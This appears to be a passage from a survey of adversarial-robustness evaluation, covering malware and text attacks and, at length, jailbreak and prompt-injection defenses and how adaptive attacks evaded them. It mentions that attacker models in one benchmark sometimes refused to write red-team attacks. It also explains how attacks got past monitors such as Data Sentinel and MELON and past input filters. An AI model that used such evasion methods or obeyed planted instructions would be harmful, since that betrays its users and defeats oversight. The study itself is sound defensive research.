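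Javeri and colleagues report success rates, queries per successful attack and the loss of clean accuracy, but not the number of accounts an attack needs or its price. A defense that answers every query raises no false alarms, but it can still make the scores less useful. On ImageNet, gradient confusion changed the returned probabilities by an average total of 0.58, about twice as much as noise on the logits did (0.26). This exceeds the defense's limit of 0.5, probably because a final rescaling step comes after the limit is applied. Changes this large are a substantial drawback for anyone who uses the scores to decide which cases need a human check.

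Success rates for transfer attacks should be reported separately, since an attacker who computes adversarial examples on a substitute model may need only one query to the real one. Chen and colleagues state that their defense can't detect these attacks, and suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains on adversarial examples from other networks. In their test, this training cut the success rate of transferred single-step examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as the network's error rate on clean images, which the training had raised from 7.8% to 14.6%.

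## Evaluation in malware, text and other non-image domains

An image is still a valid image after an attacker changes its pixels within a budget. In other domains, most small changes to a model's input produce something that can't exist or is useless to the attacker. A modified program must still run, and a modified sentence must keep its meaning. An evaluation that ignores these constraints can count impossible inputs as successful attacks, or make a defense look effective because it resists inputs that no attacker could send.

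### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the distinction between the problem space and the feature space. The problem space consists of objects z, such as apps or PDF files. A feature mapping φ turns each object into a list of numbers x = φ(z), which the classifier takes as input, and these lists make up the feature space. PGD changes x directly, but an attacker trying to evade a real detector has to change z.

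Many feature vectors don't correspond to any real object. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from botnet detection, which looks for traffic from networks of hijacked computers. The features include the number of connections, the total number of bytes and the bytes per connection. Ten connections of 500 bytes each total 5,000 bytes. If PGD raises the total to 5,200 and leaves the other two features unchanged, no real traffic has those values.

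Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to specify four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** covers what must stay the same, such as a program's behaviour on a set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the object would accept it as normal.
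- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives steps that involve no machine learning, such as deleting unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually alters features the attacker didn't intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ and applies a series of transformations T, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta .$$

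Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any total above zero. An app scores 3, and the attacker wants to add a feature with weight −4, which would bring the score to −1. If the code for that feature also adds another with weight +1.5, the score ends up at 0.5 and the detector still flags the app.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. A defense that stops every allowed feature-space attack would therefore stop every problem-space attack, but only if the allowed changes include every feature change a real attacker can make. An l_p budget often leaves some of these out, because adding harmless material to a program can easily change many features. The reverse of the result holds if the attacker can produce every allowed feature change, as with images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately.

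### Evading an Android malware detector

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two Android malware detectors, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malware. The first, DREBIN, is a linear classifier that checks for features such as permissions and web addresses. The second, Sec-SVM, is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. In their tests, the attacker knew everything about the detector and added parts of harmless apps to malicious ones.

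Every app the attack managed to build evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM. The code-analysis software crashed on some apps, so the success rate over all apps is lower than 100%. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but the finished apps looked much like those that evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Counting changed features had therefore overstated the robustness of Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM also caught only 69% of the unmodified malware in the test set, compared with 90% for DREBIN.

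### Adversarial sentences

Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, because a reader can see any altered word, so researchers have to decide what counts as a valid adversarial sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) proposed four constraints: the sentence should keep its meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, and not look altered. Some attackers need to meet only some of these constraints. Someone distributing a pirated book, for example, can let the text look altered.

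They then checked two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced one of them, GeneticAttack, and reported that people found its sentences similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues considered "similar" too loose, because two sentences can differ by one word and mean opposite things. Instead, they asked people whether the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4.

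GeneticAttack's sentences scored 2.70, and those of the other attack, TextFooler, scored 3.28. According to a grammar checker, 32% of GeneticAttack's outputs and 50% of TextFooler's had more errors than the original text. People could tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". A classifier that changes its label from positive to negative on the altered review may well be correct.

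Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with the grammar checker on and stricter limits on how much the meaning of each word and the whole sentence could change. They set the limits by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table shows the share of inputs on which each version fooled BERT, a widely used language model.

| Dataset | TextFooler | With stricter constraints |
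|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, other texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets. Removing the limit on word similarity made the most difference, raising the success rate back to between 53% and 87%. Switching off the grammar checker raised it by less than two points.

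They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over GeneticAttack came from its looser constraints. Under identical constraints, GeneticAttack's search had a slightly higher success rate (12.0% against 10.6% on MR), but it used over 4,000 queries per sentence, compared with 27 for TextFooler's. Success rates are comparable only when attacks face the same constraints, as with perturbation budgets for images.

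A second evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), likewise found that most text attacks fool the classifier but often produce unnatural sentences and fail to preserve the correct label. These findings mean that earlier studies overstated how well the attacks work, but they don't prove that the classifiers are robust. The stricter version swaps only single words, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would do against full paraphrases.

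### Training against unrealistic attacks

Realistic attacks can be slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that generating one realistic malware example took 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for one PGD example. Defenders would therefore like to train on the faster examples and still be protected against realistic attacks.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this on four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use a document's structure, and two versions of PDFRate use its content and metadata. The realistic attack was EvadeML, which repeatedly alters a file and runs the altered versions in an isolated environment to confirm that they are still malicious. The defense, a form of adversarial training, retrained the detector on the files that had evaded it until the attack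 found no new ones or a set number of rounds had passed.

They did this once with EvadeML and once with a feature-space attack. The table gives the share of 100 new malicious files on which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attack | EvadeML | Feature-space attack with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
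| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

For the two structure-based detectors, training in feature space left a large gap. For PDFRate it was as good as training on the real attack or better, so the choice of features matters. (An earlier study had reported 0% for SL2013 without retraining. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in EvadeML's code that had made the attack look stronger than it was.)

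The last column uses what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious function. Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved. When the simulated attacker could not change these features, feature-space training closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost.

Training on EvadeML protected poorly against other attacks. In most cases, MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files, evaded the EvadeML-trained detectors every time, but it never evaded those trained with conserved features. However, MalGAN outputs lists of features, not files, and Tong and colleagues assumed that someone could build the matching files. Side-effect features could make that difficult. Another attack exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction code. It reduced the robustness of the EvadeML-trained version with numerical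 features to about 30%, while the version trained in feature space stayed at 100%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question in three domains. The table gives accuracy against a realistic attack for models with no special training, models trained on an unrealistic attack, and models trained on a realistic one. For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words; for the other two domains, it was PGD.

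| Data | Realistic attack | No special training | Unrealistic | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
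| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave a little protection on text, complete protection on botnet traffic and none on malware. Using four times as many of these examples didn't improve the results for text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks move an input. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE pushed the features in nearly the same direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). On malware the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved the features about 2,000 times as far.

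The malware experiment doesn't separate the effect of realism from the effect of size, because the unrealistic examples also involved far smaller changes. PGD was also handicapped because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the examples on a neural network instead. But a search method that needs no gradients and respects known rules of the file format did no better (75.75%), so poor gradients can't be the whole explanation.

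The perfect botnet scores also need careful interpretation because they cover only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged all traffic would score 100% too. Dyrmishi and colleagues' AUC doesn't rule out this possibility, because AUC doesn't depend on the detection threshold. For Rbot, the AUC was 63.5%, not far above chance.

For text, "realistic" is a generous label, because Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler often changed the meaning of sentences. Dyrmishi and colleagues relied on a proofreading service, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. Such a service can't detect a change in meaning when the sentence is still grammatical.

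### What real attackers do

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities looked for someone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack but could not identify anyone, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Gradient-based attacks seem especially unlikely against network intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in a network's traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see these systems' gradients, that the systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries, and that their features depend heavily on one another. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly, without queries or any knowledge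 of the model.

However, malware developers do use feedback. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites research showing that they often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. This is a gradient-free query attack, like those in the previous section.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses gradients. A defender who catches a file usually can't tell how its creator found the changes, and a file that evades detection may never be studied. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection differently, using the gradient-based method GCG and assuming that a real attacker could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. That is plausible, since random search works well against image classifiers, but the attacker would probably need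 many more attempts.

*A No-Defense Defense* concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks in intrusion detection achieve too little to justify their drawbacks. That may be right, but a system without such a defense still has to withstand the simple changes that attackers do make. An evaluation should therefore include blind changes, to estimate how a detector will fare against common attackers, and the strongest attack available, to estimate how badly it could fail against a determined one.

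### Detectors that change over time

Malware changes constantly, so a trained detector gradually gets worse, a problem called concept drift. If an evaluator splits files from all periods at random, the detector trains on files newer than some of its test files, which inflates its measured accuracy. Pierazzi and colleagues knew this but split their apps at random to isolate the effect of the attack. With older training data, they couldn't have told whether an app evaded the detector because of their changes or because it was new.

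Splitting training and test files by date requires reliable dates. BODMAS, a standard collection for this purpose, records when each file first appeared, but *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that a file's creation time is generally unknown. A file may circulate for months before anyone records it, so some "new" test files may resemble the training data and make the detector look better than it is.

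Companies deal with drift by retraining on recent files, but labelling these takes expert time. AdvDA, a Windows malware detector, needs only a few new labels because it learns features that look alike in old and new files. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests AdvDA over five monthly updates with two attacks. PGD changes the features and has full access to the model. MalGuise changes the program itself without breaking it and uses only the detector's scores. The table gives attack success rates.

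| Additional training | PGD | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| PGD examples, new files only | 28.6% | No protection |
| PGD examples, old and new files | As low as 3.2% | No protection |
| MalGuise examples, new files only | No protection | 5.1% |
| MalGuise examples, old and new files | No protection | 3.2% |

A low success rate for one attack did not indicate how well the other would do. The gap between PGD's 100% success rate and MalGuise's 13% doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the PGD attacker also knew far more about the model. MalGuise's rate also depends on its fixed search budget.

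The best defense also depended on the attack. Against PGD, the detector needed to train on adversarial versions of both old and new files. Against MalGuise, adding adversarial versions of old files lowered the attack's success rate by only 1.9 points, reduced malware detection accuracy by 32% to 44%, and required 76.8 times the training resources. A detector that adapts every month would need those extra resources for every update.

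## Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to break its developer's rules, for example by disguising a request for weapon instructions. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Injections matter most for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a mail program, because a planted instruction can make them forward private data or send money.

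A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing to answer, but an agent that reads a planted instruction has to ignore it and still finish the user's task using the rest of the text, so refusing the task is also a partial failure.

### Why these defenses are harder to test

PGD doesn't work directly on text, and no formula measures how harmful an answer is. Researchers therefore optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the answer opens with an agreeing phrase. GCG replaces one token at a time and is slow. With its original settings, it uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a 20-token string.

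Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random. The coding agents in the Claudini experiments found much stronger versions, but they had the model's weights and a fixed target text. Skilled people often do better than these algorithms, using invented roles, conversations that escalate over several turns, and social engineering. With images, algorithms did better than people, since nobody finds an adversarial perturbation by hand.

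It is also unclear which successful attacks should count. A user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful answer but learns nothing new. Companies update their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat a test on the same system. A defense that refuses every request stops all jailbreaks, so evaluators also have to measure how useful the model still is, which depends on what its users want from it.

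### Errors by the judge

Most jailbreak studies use a program to judge whether an answer is harmful, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model instructed to grade. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the verdicts of both kinds of judge with human majority votes on 596 answers from the validation data of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

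| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Three chat models | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.65 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The measured attack success rate is the true rate times recall, divided by precision. If half of a model's answers are harmful and these precision and recall figures carry over, the classifier would give a success rate of 58% and the best chat model 35% to 40%. The worst chat model would give 3% to 4%, making a model with no defense look almost safe.

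Gao recommends that papers report a judge's precision and recall and correct the success rate for precision. That correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful answers the judge missed, so an evaluator also has to divide by recall. In the example, correcting for precision alone would give a rate of 3% for the worst judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that chat-model judges become less reliable when the attack, the model or the type of request changes. At least one of these changes in nearly every test of a new defense. Rando and colleagues add that a defense can get a near-perfect score if it filters answers with a program similar to the judge, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter.

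Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks because an evaluator only has to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, as Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

### Twelve defenses and four attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses of four types. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the study at USENIX Security in 2026.

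- Prompting defenses change the text around the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective passage that an optimizer has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe.
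- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All four kinds of attacker repeat the same cycle. They propose attacks, score them, and use the best ones to write new ones.

| Attacker | Method | What it can see | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG, used only against RPO | The model's weights | GCG's published settings |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes attacks, and training rewards it for the ones that score well | The probability of the target text | 32 sessions of five tries per case |
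| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attacks, and another model scores them from 1 to 10 | The agent's outputs and any filter's score | 800 queries per case |
| People | More than 500 contestants write attacks by hand | The agent's reasoning and actions | $20,000 in prizes |

The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of each defense's paper, whereas the contestants didn't know whether a defense was running.

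The next table gives results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent carries out a user's tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect it. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign-70B is one of the twelve defenses, so the first row shows its results with no other defense added.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Meta-SecAlign-70B, static | Meta-SecAlign-70B, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
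|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report that the attack success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under search. The 1% is weak evidence for Spotlighting, because the rate on that model was only 5% without the defense. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely changed the static rate. GPT-5 Mini had a static rate of 0% with every defense and with none, so any defense would look perfect in a static test on that model.

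The results for GPT-5 Mini are also the least damaging to the defenses. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success from 75% to 47%, which doesn't fit the conclusion that prompting defenses add nothing. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to close the gap. But they ran the search only once per case and acknowledge that its results vary a lot between runs, so we can't tell from the table whether prompting defenses help.

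Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defenses on other benchmarks. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and always bypassed Data Sentinel. During the StruQ tests, the attacker raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which didn't reveal any real weakness. To guard against such tricks, they checked the successful attacks by hand.

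### Why each type of defense failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching remind the model of the user's task. Many successful attacks presented the planted instruction as a required step in that task, so emphasizing the task didn't help. Placing the harmful request in a fictional setting was enough to defeat RPO.

Training on a fixed set of attacks taught the models to resist little beyond those attacks. Most of the successful attacks on these models imitated instructions from the system's operator. Image classifiers trained on weak attacks also resisted little beyond the attacks used in training.

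The filters had been trained on harmless text and known attacks. The attacks that got past them often read like ordinary office notices, and without context, nothing marked them as attacks. A stricter filter would catch more of them but would also block more legitimate text. The existing filters already interfered with legitimate work, as an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its users' tasks with Protect AI or PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter.

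Companies often stack several filters. If three filters each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. But filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks, and an attacker can search for text that all three miss. Nasr and colleagues report that they also got past combinations of filters, though they don't give success rates. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

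Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. An attack evaded this check by redefining the task without interfering with the key, so that a request to judge a message's sentiment became a request to detect spam. The system then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

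MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action must have come from the untrusted text. Without knowledge of this check, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker that knew how MELON worked raised the success rate to 95%, without needing the hidden summarization request, by writing instructions that applied only during the real task.

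The contestants broke all 29 of the scenarios that the search attack also tried, while the search broke 69% of them. This comparison counts a scenario as broken if any of the hundreds of contestants succeeded, whereas the search had one run. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

### Optimized strings and repeated attempts

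Zhan and colleagues had already shown that adaptive gradient attacks could defeat eight prompt-injection defenses on small models whose weights the attacker knows. They used 100 test cases and two agents, based on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Without defenses, the planted instructions alone succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The defenses mostly lowered these rates, to as low as 12% on Vicuna. When the attacks also included optimized strings, they succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both agents.

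They adapted the attack to each defense. To evade a detector, they minimized a weighted sum of a loss for the agent and a loss for the detector, as many attacks on image detectors do. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but 1% of the optimized ones. When the agent and the detector tokenized text differently, the attack alternated between the two losses, much like selective gradient descent on images.

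Another defense paraphrases the untrusted text, which destroys an optimized string. To get around this, Zhan and colleagues first found a string that controls the agent, then a second string that makes the paraphrasing model reproduce the first one word for word.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the attacks on undefended agents, but this doesn't mean the defenses did harm. The undefended agents faced only the plain instructions, without optimized strings. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defenses affected ordinary use.

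An attacker without access to a model's weights can still learn from failed attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the ICML conference, one language model attacked another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw all the earlier responses, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The benchmark paired Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every combination over 21 scenarios, for 945 contests.

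| Defender | Broken in round one | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher final figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still rising at round 15. In a separate test on three scenarios with the same number of tries, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none.

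Part of the rise comes from the benchmark's design. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios until attacks could succeed over several rounds, which favours attackers who keep trying. The final rates may still be too low, because the attacking models sometimes refused to write attacks and had far fewer tries than the 800 in the search by Nasr and colleagues.

An average failure rate can hide a serious weakness. In one scenario, the defender must keep a password secret. In a repeat with 60 contests per model, Opus failed 30 times, GPT-5.4 6 times and Gemini 3 times. In another scenario, the attacker forges an improved review score to get a paper accepted. The forgery succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none. Adding a paragraph that told the defender to trust the main task over later additions cut successful forgeries from 13 of 45 to zero,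 but the password leaked in 18 of 45 contests both with and without it.

### Defenses with adaptive results

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents against attacks that a second model invented, and found that a more successful attacker doesn't always produce a more robust agent. On one small model, the attack method PISmith succeeded 69% of the time during the search for training examples, though its attacks were mostly rewordings of the same trick. RL-Hammer succeeded 33% of the time. But after training, the worst-case success rate of new attacks was 47.5% against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

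PIPETTE rewards the attacking model for successful strategies it hasn't used before. The training then teaches the agent to check the text it has just read for instructions, and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. The table gives attack success rates on 40 AgentDojo cases. TAP searches by branching and pruning candidate attacks. The genetic search is similar to the one Nasr and colleagues used.

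| Model | Defense | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD (another trained defense) | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

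PIPETTE kept most of the agents' usefulness. The Qwen agent completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93.8% before training. On tasks attacked with the genetic search, it completed 90% of its users' requests, down from 97.5%.

These are good results against a weak attacker. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters and about 250 tries per case. It succeeded 12.5% of the time against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign. The search by Nasr and colleagues, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker, succeeded 96% of the time against the 70B version. The 8B agent also completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task too. With 40 cases, even zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of about 7%.

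He et al. distinguish attackers who refine an attack over repeated attempts from attackers who know how the defense works. Their threat model includes both, but their searches contained no instructions specific to PIPETTE. A fully adaptive test would target the agent's two checks, for example by making the attacker's action look like part of the user's request, a tactic that worked against the prompting defenses.

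### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Other designs assume that planted text will sometimes take control of the model, so they restrict what it can do. In CaMeL, one model uses only the user's request to write a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and passes on the facts the plan needs. If the plan is fixed in advance, planted text can't add a step to it.

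Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because their attack would certainly have failed in most of the cases they chose. Five of them had helped design CaMeL, but the reason is fair. They also warn that these designs suit only some tasks. An agent can't plan everything in advance if its next step depends on the contents of an email.

He and colleagues tested CaMeL with a small Qwen model. It cut the average success rate of five static attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 57.7%. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of its users' tasks with CaMeL and 44.5% without it. They didn't run adaptive attacks on CaMeL.

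*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates what can be proved about a design from what can only be measured. Each input gets a trust level based on its source, such as the operator, the user, a document or the web. Anything computed from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. A small program outside the model then allows an action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. Because the model doesn't make this decision, Shkolnikov could prove that untrusted text can't authorize an action, however persuasive it is.

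The proof assumes that the operator labels every source correctly and that the controlling program is uncompromised. It doesn't cover the wording of the answer, so planted text could still mislead the user. To reduce that risk, the system has the model strip commands from untrusted text before using it. On a held-out test with Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered answer quality by about 4%. Under adaptive attack, the share resisted was 87%, and the proven limit on actions held. These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody else seems to have attacked the system yet.

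### Unlimited attackers and the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept a defense if breaking it would take more computation than any current technology can supply, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

A company may claim only that its defense makes an attack cost more than it is worth. Nasr and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the search attack first succeeded was 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. On all four models tested, no defense raised the median to more than about 3.5 times its undefended level. These medians leave out the cases where the attack failed, so they understate the number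 of queries needed, especially against PIGuard. Human attacks were also fairly cheap. The contest's $20,000 in prizes comes to $500 for each of its 40 challenges, all of which contestants broke, though this leaves out their unpaid time.

An attacker may not see how a victim's agent responds to a planted email, but can test attacks on their own account if they have access to the same product. Jain and colleagues replayed the attack texts from 62 successful contests without changes. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the same model and 11.8% against a different one. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

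The attacker therefore runs the search once and can reuse the result against everyone whose agent runs on the same model. The cost per victim is the cost of the search divided by the number of agents that will read the planted text, and a single web page can reach thousands.

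## Public contests and the practices of cryptography

Small research teams broke most of the defenses described so far, and they chose their own targets. A public contest lets anyone attack under the same rules and often pays those who succeed. If no one breaks a defense, that is evidence for it, but the strength of the evidence depends on who took part, what they could see of the defense and how long they had.

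### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

When Mądry and colleagues published their adversarially trained networks in 2017, they wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack theirs. In *MNIST Challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) asked attackers to submit altered versions of all 10,000 test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. They published the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret. They published a hash of the weights file so that anyone could later check that they hadn't swapped in another network. The only prize was a place on the leaderboard.

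While the weights were secret, the best attack left the model with 92.76% accuracy. After the team released them in October 2017, its own baseline attack, PGD with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Nine other entrants submitted stronger attacks over the next four years, and the best, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%.

The CIFAR-10 version, *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017), had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The leaderboard for the phase when the model's weights were secret lists only the organizers' baseline attacks, the best of which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. With the weights public, 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 47.04%, and by August 2018 the best attack had reduced it to 44.71%. AutoAttack later measured 44.04%.

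This is strong evidence, because the attackers had the weights and plenty of time, and accuracy still fell only slightly. But it covers only the stated budgets. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that the digit network was still highly vulnerable to l2 changes, and that it was less robust than an undefended network when the attacker could alter a few pixels by any amount.

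### The 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a larger contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Teams submitted attack and defense programs. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255, and then ran every defense on the altered images. Attacks couldn't query the defenses and had five seconds per image. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on the follow-up contest, reports that they ran on a machine with one Tesla K80 graphics processor. The final round drew 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

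| Defense | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that removes perturbations | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Defense with the best worst case | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' strongest baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

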